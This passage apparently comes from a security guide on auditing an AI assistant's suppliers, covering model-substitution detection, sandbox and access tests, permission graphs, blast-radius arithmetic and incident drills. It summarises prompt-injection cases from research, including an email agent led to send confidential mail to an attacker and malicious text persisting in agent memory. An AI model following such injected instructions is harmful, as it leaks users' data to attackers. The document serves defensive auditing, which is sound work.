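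*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to catch providers that substitute only some answers. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the answers a little, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to give. The auditor uses a local copy of the claimed model to work out how surprising each answer is. The surprise of a word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so unlikely words score high. For a whole answer:

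z = (total surprise − expected total surprise) / standard deviation

The auditor then adjusts the local copy's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, until the z values add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the effect of legitimate settings. Answers with z above 3 remain suspicious. The auditor counts them and compares the total with the counts the genuine model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, using the most lenient of these as the threshold.

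The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest interfaces. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. Gao's test, adapted to allow for the same honest configurations, never caught the substitutes it was tried on. But *API-TAIL* also missed the substitute every time in one combination, in which the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served from its developer's platform. Doubling the number of requests made no difference.

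An audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor. But the auditor needs the model's weights, so A could not use the method on M's closed model.

For a closed model, A can at least compare today's answers with earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 interfaces every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. It used the probabilities returned with each word, which not every provider offers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) checked 53 interfaces daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per interface per year.

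At that price, A has little reason not to monitor M. A would learn from the results that something had changed, but not what, and would not notice if M had served the wrong model from the first day. D cannot easily run the test itself, because A's application adds its own instructions and documents to every question, but D can ask A for the results.

Cai and colleagues consider special hardware a possible way to prove which model a provider has loaded. A protected area of the chip could sign a statement identifying the model. The provider would have to adopt such hardware, and the customer would have to trust the chip. *AIBoMGen* points out that researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in these protected areas.

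### Trying what is supposed to be impossible

An access claim is often easier to test than a model, because D or A can attempt what the claim rules out. Somebody could have done this in Irregular's test networks. In the invented example, if A opens customers' attachments in a container that it describes as closed to the internet, D or A can try to reach the internet from inside that container.

1. D sets up a server outside both companies' networks that logs every connection and every lookup of its name.
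2. Someone contacts the server from an ordinary computer, to confirm that the log works.
3. A runs a small program inside the container that tries to reach the server by name, by numerical address and through any service the container may use, such as a package registry.
4. D reads the server's log.
5. A repeats the test whenever it rebuilds the container, and preferably each time the container starts.

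The log should include DNS lookups because a program can send data out inside the domain name it looks up, even if every other connection fails. The test has to run in the real container, with the account and settings that A uses for attachments, since a neighboring machine may have different rules. If the log shows a connection, A's claim is false. If it shows none, D knows only that these routes were closed during the test.

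D and A can test other claims in much the same way.

| A's claim (all invented) | Test | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The token for T cannot delete tickets | A uses it to try to delete a dummy ticket | The ticket disappears |
| Cancelled tokens stop working | D cancels a test approval at R, and A tries both the access token and the refresh token | R returns a record or a new token |
| Three engineers and one program can read the token store | Another employee of A tries to open it | The store opens |
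| Customers see only their own records | D writes as one dummy customer and asks about another | The assistant reveals anything about the second customer |

A failed attempt can be misleading. If A mistypes the dummy ticket's number, T will refuse the request whatever the token allows, so somebody should confirm that an authorised account can delete the same ticket. The test of the token store covers only the employee who tried, so A should also check the store's permission list and use the attempt to find out whether the list is enforced.

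The last test in the table needs many repetitions because the assistant's answers vary. If a trick works once in 50 attempts, a single attempt has a 98% chance of missing it. After 150 attempts without a leak, D can be about 95% confident that this trick works less than 2% of the time. A stranger may still think of a trick that works more often.

D should use dummy records and get A's written permission, ideally through the audit clause in the contract. A's permission does not cover M's or C's systems.

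### Events that call for a new check

A true record can become false overnight. The table lists events that should prompt D to check part of its map again.

| Event | What may be different | What D should check |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | How the model treats hidden instructions | The model's entry, and the tests with dummy customers |
| New tool | What the agent can do | The tool's own credential, its scope, and whether it runs without asking |
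| New subcontractor | Who holds records or can change software | The boundary, how long the new company keeps data, and who there can read it |
| Staff change | Who has access, and who understands the system | Whether the leaver's accounts and keys still work, and who now looks after the entries |
| Acquisition of a supplier | Administrators, cloud accounts and contract terms | All of the supplier's entries, beginning with the people who can read the tokens |

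If the administrator who approved A's assistant leaves D, D should find out whether the approval depends on that person's account and who can now cancel it.

D will hear about some of these events through the notices it negotiated with A, and can spot others in the consoles at R and T. But A probably won't announce that an engineer has resigned, so D also needs a regular check, perhaps every quarter, for unreported changes. The check after an event can be much smaller. If A replaces only the embedding model, D needs a new hash and record for that model, and a few test questions to see whether the search still works.

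Regular snapshots miss most agents that exist only briefly. Suppose A's refund version, in the invented example, starts a new agent for each of 500 refunds a day, and each agent lasts two minutes. A daily snapshot would have a 0.14% chance of catching any particular agent (two minutes out of 1,440) and would catch fewer than one of the 500 on average. Hourly snapshots would catch about 17 a day. An agent could receive a token with far too much access at 10:02, misuse it and be gone by 10:04, and neither the 10:00 nor the 11:00 snapshot would show anything unusual.

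A should therefore record each agent when it starts, including the version of its instructions, its tools, its credential and the employee it acts for, and add the time when it ends. The operational AIBOM study captures its records at similar moments, though it tested this on data analyses, not agents. Most of the 500 agents a day are copies of one design, so D can check that design once per version instead of inspecting all 500.

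D can then compare A's list of agents with the issuer's log of tokens. A token without a matching agent needs an explanation, as does an agent with more access than its design allows. This comparison works only if each agent gets its own token.

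## Joining the records and calculating what a compromise could reach

In the invented example, D has checked its component records, access grants and suppliers' answers as far as it can, but they are still separate lists. To find out how much someone who stole the password of A's support engineer could read, D has to join the lists and follow the permissions from one to the next.

### Merging lists from several companies

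A program often has one name at the company that runs it and another in a customer's console. D should therefore give each component or account a single entry that lists every name and identifier any party uses for it. Matching records by exact identifier is much safer than matching them by name.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) joined records this way on a large scale in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*. They started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged, for example because the file could run code when opened. They searched public code on GitHub for each model's exact identifier, then looked for software packages, further-trained models and running applications connected with that model. They found that 3,757 of the models (22%) were referenced in at least one project. One flagged model, which classifies the sentiment of a text, appeared in 449 code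 repositories and 82 applications, and 24 other models were derived from it.

An exact search produces few false matches, but it misses copies saved under a new name. The links between models also depend on metadata tags, which may be missing. The reference counts are therefore probably too low, although a reference in a repository doesn't prove that anyone runs the program.

D can make two kinds of mistake when matching accounts. If it merges two different accounts, the map will show a route that doesn't exist, and someone will waste time investigating it. If it enters one account twice under different names, the map will miss a real route. The second mistake is worse because nobody will notice it. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), which tests AI systems on questions about cloud security, also treats underestimating reach as the worse error, because it lowers the priority of the asset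 that matters most. When D is unsure whether two entries are the same account, it should keep both and link them as "possibly the same".

Each entry also needs a source and a date, so that a later reader can tell a contradiction from a change.

| Subject (all invented) | Evidence | Entry in the merged map |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's name | "support-assistant-prod" in A's records, 2 June; "Helpdesk Connector" in R's console, 5 June | One holder with both names, matched by its application identifier at R |
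| Scope of the ticket token | "Read-only" in A's manual, 14 January; read and write in T's console, 5 June | Both scopes with their dates; calculations use read and write |
| Backups of the token store | "None" in A's written answers, 2 June; "weekly" from A's engineer on a call, 9 June | Both answers, and a possible link from a backup to the tokens |
| Outside administrators of A's cloud account | "A support partner", without a name, 2 June | An unnamed company with a possible link to A's cloud account |

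D should keep A's answer of "none" about backups, because deleting it would hide the fact that A contradicted itself and needs to be asked again. D should also draw the unnamed partner on the map like any other party. D can then run each calculation twice, once with only the confirmed links and once with the possible links added. If the possible links change the result a lot, for example by doubling it, D should ask A about them next, but if they barely change it, D can leave the question for later.

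### Following the access grants

D can now draw the merged records as a graph. Each component, account or set of data is a point, and each access grant is an arrow from its holder to the resource. Grants 6 and 7 belong to the two tokens, but anyone who can read the token store has the tokens, so D draws these two arrows from the store.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a similar graph, in which an arrow means that one party may access or influence another. D should label influence separately from access, because a stranger who tries to manipulate A's assistant through a ticket may fail, while the engineer's password works every time.

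To find everything within reach of a starting point, a person or program follows four steps:

1. Mark the starting point and put it on a waiting list.
2. Take the next point off the list and look at every arrow that leaves it.
3. If an arrow leads to an unmarked point, mark that point, note the arrow, and add the point to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty. The marked points are the reach.

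The marks keep the search from looping, and the notes let D reconstruct a route to each point. In the invented example, the search from the support-engineer account runs as follows.

| Point examined | Arrow followed | Newly reached |
|---|---|---|
| A's support-engineer account | Grant 4 | A's cloud account |
| A's cloud account | Grant 5 | Token store |
| Token store | Grant 6 | 200,000 customer records |
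| Token store | Grant 7 | 50,000 tickets |

If each ticket counts as one record, the account reaches 250,000 records. A's list contains the route to the tokens and D's contains the number of records they open, so neither A nor D could have worked this out from its own list. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* describes the same difficulty in cloud accounts, where trust between accounts matters a great deal but is hard to see from any one interface.

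D can also run the search backwards, from the customer records to everything that can reach them. This finds the cloud account, the engineer and A's application, which reads the token store through grant 3. An attacker who took over the application could reach the records without the engineer's password.

Security engineers often call reach the "blast radius". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it as what one mistake or compromise can affect before a new authorization decision is required. By this definition, D can stop the search at a grant that requires a person to approve each use, provided the system that receives the request enforces the approval. Telling the agent to ask first is not enough, because a hijacked agent can ignore the instruction.

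### From reach to expected exposure

To compare risks, D also needs to consider how likely a compromise is. Suppose, in the invented example, that thieves have a 2% chance of taking over the engineer's account in any year, and that they copy everything within reach if they succeed. Then:

expected exposure = yearly chance × records within reach = 0.02 × 250,000 = 5,000 records a year

This is a long-run average. On average, the thieves would get nothing in 49 years out of 50 and all 250,000 records in the other.

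Suppose that R lets D limit the customer token to the 2,000 records in open cases. The reach falls to 52,000 records and the expected exposure to 0.02 × 52,000 = 1,040 records a year, a reduction of 79%. Tickets now make up 96% of the remaining reach, so D should look at the ticket token next. The limit protects less against a thief who keeps access for a long time, because new cases keep opening. If a case stays open for five days on average, about 400 open each day, and a thief with access for 30 days could read roughly 14,000 customer records.

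A's unnamed support partner could raise the figure. Suppose it turns out to be a subcontractor with a second account that has the same rights and the same 2% risk, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that thieves take over at least one account is:

1 − (0.98 × 0.98) = 3.96%

With the original token, the expected exposure is 0.0396 × 250,000 = 9,900 records a year. Adding the two risks would give 4% and 10,000 records, because it double-counts the rare year in which both accounts are compromised.

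Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, use the sum of the individual risks as a cautious estimate because it is never too low, however the risks are related. The sum is also close to the exact figure for a few unlikely events, but for 50 independent accounts with a 2% risk each, it is 100%, while the true chance of losing at least one is 64%.

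If one person uses both accounts on the same laptop, a thief may well get both or neither. The chance then returns to 2% and the exposure to 5,000. Taipale and Lainio treat a party with several roles as a single possible compromise and combine everything it can reach before counting. D should do the same with an engineer who appears in the records under two names, or it will count the same risk twice.

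### What the figures leave out

The calculation counts only records that a thief could read. Grant 7 also allows changes to tickets, so the thief could delete complaints or plant hidden instructions for the assistant. One altered ticket that triggers a large refund might cost D more than a thousand copied tickets.

It also assumes that nobody notices the thief. If R raises an alarm after 10,000 unusual reads and D cancels the token at once, the other 190,000 customer records stay safe. D should subtract those records in advance only if it has tested the alarm.

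Shared causes of failure are harder to include. A flaw in C's login system might expose A and several of D's other suppliers on the same day. D's average loss over many years might hardly change, but its worst year would be much worse than D would estimate by calculating the loss from each supplier separately. Taipale and Lainio's model also excludes attacks through tampered software and attacks that move between systems without using credentials. D can include some of these attacks by adding an arrow from each library's publisher to the application that runs the library.

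The 2% probability is the weakest number because it is only an assumption. Taipale and Lainio also take the probabilities as given. With 0.5%, the original exposure would be 1,250 records a year, and with 5% it would be 12,500. But limiting the customer token cuts the exposure by 79% whatever the probability, so the method is much better for comparing fixes than for deciding how much insurance to buy.

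### Ranking fixes without probabilities

D can often rank fixes using only what a compromise could reach. It changes one arrow at a time, repeats the search from each likely starting point, and compares the results.

| Fix (all invented) | Reach from the engineer's account | Reach from A's application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Limit the customer token to 2,000 records | 52,000 | 52,000 |
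| Limit the ticket token to 2,000 tickets | 202,000 | 202,000 |
| Remove grant 5, so that A's cloud account can't read the token store | 0 | 250,000 |

Limiting the customer token is better than limiting the ticket token, whichever starting point is compromised. If the two cost about the same, D should limit the customer token first, however likely each compromise is.

Removing grant 5 is harder to compare, because it blocks the engineer's route completely but leaves the application's route open. It saves 250,000 records from one starting point, while limiting the customer token saves 198,000 from both. If p is the chance that thieves take over the engineer's account and q is the chance that they take over the application, removing grant 5 is better when:

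250,000 × p > 198,000 × (p + q), or p > 3.8 × q

D therefore only has to judge whether the engineer's account is about four times as likely to be compromised as the application, which it can do without knowing either probability. If D has no reason to think so, it should limit the token first.

Another possible fix is to keep the two tokens in separate stores with separate administrators. If each administrator's account had a 2% risk, the expected exposure would still be 0.02 × 200,000 + 0.02 × 50,000 = 5,000 records a year, but a single break-in would expose at most 200,000 records instead of 250,000. Taipale and Lainio replayed recorded service traffic with up to six separate domains and found expected impact up to 36% lower than with one, though the risks were synthetic. In their model, separating domains can reduce expected impact by shortening the chains in which one credential gives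 access to others.

### When a permission can create other permissions

The zero in the table may be wrong, because grant 4 lets the engineer administer A's cloud account, and an administrator could probably restore grant 5 in a minute.

Reach is easy to compute when permissions are fixed. The search follows each arrow at most once, so doubling the number of arrows about doubles the search time. If permission holders can add arrows, D has to determine whether any sequence of changes could create a path from the engineer to the records. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

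They describe a system's permissions as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a user or program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Commands change the table. Each command checks that certain cells contain certain rights, then performs a fixed series of operations that add or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects or objects. In one example, a command lets a file's owner give any subject the right to read it. The table is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that did not have it before.

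Anyone asking this question first needs to leave out the trusted parties. In the invented example, D's administrator can always approve another application at R, so including the administrator would make the answer "unsafe" every time. D wants to know what could happen without the administrator's help.

The proof uses a set of permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol on the square becomes a right that the subject has over itself. Ownership links each square to the next. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and a command creates another subject when the machine needs more tape. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether this will happen, so no algorithm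 can predict for every permission system whether a right will leak.

Despite this result, D may still be able to settle the question for its own system. Harrison and colleagues stress that restricted cases can be decidable, and give an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, report an error in the original proof about how hard that case is to compute. The question is also decidable if commands cannot create subjects or objects, but finding the answer may take too long to be practical. According to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, the problem remains undecidable in the monotonic case, where deletions are banned and rights can only accumulate.

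The take-grant model makes the problem tractable by allowing only four kinds of change. A subject with the "take" right over another point can copy that point's rights. A subject with the "grant" right over another point can pass its own rights to that point. A subject can also create a new point or give up a right. Under these rules, an algorithm can determine in time proportional to the size of the graph whether a right could spread to a given holder, even if subjects can create any number of points. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with presenting a system with such a linear-time answer in 1976, the same year as the undecidability result.

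Real cloud services have more complicated rules than these four, but D can use the same idea. D treats every right to administer, approve or issue permissions as if the holder had already used it fully, draws the resulting arrows, and runs the ordinary search. In the invented example, the engineer's account then reaches 250,000 records even without grant 5. Removing grant 5 therefore protects those records only if A also prevents the engineer from changing who can read the store. The method can overestimate what an account can reach, for instance if C requires a second person to approve such changes, but it always finishes.

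The same caution applies to agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that an agent without permission to delete a backup may still be able to delete it through a service that issues credentials. When agents start other agents, their reach is easier to calculate if they follow CoSAI's rule against passing on more access than they have. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that under such a rule, each agent's reach lies within that of the agent before it in the chain. If the infrastructure enforces the rule, D could calculate only the first agent's reach, since it covers all the others.

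### Studies that map AI systems as graphs

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL, an established program for drawing attack graphs, to AI agents. An attack graph includes the weaknesses an attacker needs as well as the connections between components. MulVAL works from facts and rules, and one of the new rules is that an attacker can inject instructions into an agent if the agent takes input from users, has no input filter, and uses a model with a known weakness. D could use such a rule to decide when to draw an influence arrow from a ticket to the assistant.

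The team tried ATAG on two applications. In a trip planner, a malicious instruction in the user's request sent a research agent to a website with hidden text, and the itinerary directed the traveller to a dangerous place. In an email assistant, an attacker's message led the reply-writing agent to search the mailbox for confidential mail and send the results back to the attacker. ATAG represented both attacks, each of which passed through several agents. It also ranks attack routes by multiplying the scores along each route, and these scores are based partly on published success rates for attacks on particular models.

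Because the researchers wrote the rules for these attack scenarios, the trial is good evidence that a graph can represent such attacks, but weak evidence that ATAG would find an attack nobody had thought of. ATAG's database of weaknesses had only 44 records, and the team left tests on larger systems for later.

*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested a different approach on a much larger sample. Its program reads an agent's source code and maps the links between the agent's models, instructions, tools, memory and approval rules. A model may choose a different tool on each run, so the program includes every link the code permits. The team analysed 5,399 public projects and found 238 (4.4%) in which text from a prompt could influence the use of a sensitive tool, such as one that sends messages or runs commands.

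Two of the researchers checked 100 of the warnings by hand and confirmed 73. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the route was real but AgentFlow overestimated the danger of the tool at the end, which could, for example, only read a file. They also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no warning, and found nine missed risks. If there are far more agents without a warning than with one, AgentFlow could have missed more risks than it found.

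Wang and colleagues also compared AgentFlow with three tools that produce bills of materials for AI systems or agents. On a sample of 100 projects, AgentFlow listed 2,295 components and 1,008 links between agents and their parts or other agents. One of the other tools listed 3,615 components but no such links. A longer inventory can therefore be less useful for calculating reach. AgentFlow needs Python source code and supports five agent frameworks, so in the invented example A might be able to use it, but D could not.

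Source code can show what an agent could do, but not what it did on a particular day. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine an agent's fixed parts with a record of its goals, decisions and actions while it runs, all in one graph. An investigator finds where a suspicious text or action enters the graph, traces it back to its source, follows its effects forward, and checks whether the agent had permission for each step. The team reconstructed four staged attacks, including one in which malicious text stayed in an agent's memory from one session to the next. These tests cannot show how well the method would work on a real incident with missing logs.

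These graphs mainly cover agents, models, instructions and tools. D would still have to add people's accounts at its suppliers, which is where the invented route to the 250,000 records begins.

### Using the map in an incident

Suppose, in the invented example, that A phones D to report a strange login to the support-engineer account, and D has not yet introduced the limit on the customer token. D can use the map to answer five questions.

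| Query | Answer (all invented) |
|---|---|
| What can this account reach? | The token store, 200,000 customer records and 50,000 tickets |
| Which credentials are on the route, and who can cancel them? | The customer token, which D, R or A can cancel, and the ticket token, which D, T or A can cancel |
| Who else can reach the same data? | A's application, possibly a backup, and possibly the unnamed partner |
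| What were the permissions at the time of the login? | The same as today, according to the saved version of the map |
| What stops working if D cancels the tokens? | The assistant can't look up orders or complaints, so staff have to answer |

The map shows only what the thief could have done, so D needs the logs at R and T to learn what the thief did. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how investigators can arrange logged events by time in a graph and trace an attack backwards. If R's log is complete, D may find that the thief opened 300 customer records, but if it has gaps, D has to assume that the thief could have copied all 200,000.

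D should generally cancel credentials that can create or retrieve others first, because a thief who keeps one can replace whatever D cancels. In this case, A controls the most important account, and D should not wait for A. R and T issue a new grant only after D's administrator approves it, so D can safely cancel its own tokens at once. The order is then:

1. D cancels the customer token at R, including the refresh token, because it opens the most records. A colleague cancels the ticket token at T at the same time.
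2. Meanwhile, A disables the engineer's account, ends its open sessions, and blocks any other account that could administer the cloud account, including the partner's.
3. A searches for accounts, keys and permissions that the thief may have created, and removes them.
4. A replaces every other credential that the thief could have read, such as the key for M's model.
5. D searches the tickets for passwords and keys, and changes any that it finds.
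6. D approves new, narrower tokens once A has finished its clean-up. If D did this earlier, the thief could take the new tokens from the same store.

Someone should copy the logs early, but D should not delay the first step for this. If R allowed A to obtain new grants without D's approval, D would have to ask R to block A's application completely.

A consent console may not list everything that needs cancelling. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. If A's assistant used a server with a fixed key or token, somebody might have to replace it by hand in every program that contains a copy, so the map should list those programs.

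### A timed drill

D can find out whether the map works by running a drill with dummy data.

1. D and A connect a test application to a few dummy records at R and T, keep its tokens in A's real store, and enter the connection in the map in the usual way.
2. An organiser lists the tokens that the engineer's account can reach, using the store and the consoles instead of the map.
3. Without warning, the organiser tells an employee who did not draw the map that thieves have taken over the engineer's account, and starts a clock.
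4. The employee names every token at risk, finds the people who can cancel them, and has them cancel only the dummy tokens.
5. The organiser compares the employee's list with their own, tries the cancelled tokens, and stops the clock when none of them works.

The organiser should record when the employee completed the list, when the last person who was needed answered the phone, and when the last dummy token stopped working. If the list took two minutes but A's engineer took an hour to answer, D needs a better emergency contact. If the list left out a token, the drill has failed however quickly the employee finished, because in a real theft the thief could have kept using that token.

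D can set a time limit for cancelling a stolen token based on how fast a thief could copy the data. If R lets an application read 100 records a second, a thief needs about 33 minutes to copy all 200,000 customer records. A team that cancels the token after 20 minutes could lose 120,000 records, and one that takes 40 minutes could lose them all. If the token could read only the 2,000 records in open cases, a thief could copy those in 20 seconds. No team could respond that quickly, but the thief could not use the token to read the other 198,000.

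The next drill should start from a different point, such as a tampered library in A's application, and take place while the person who maintains the map is on holiday.
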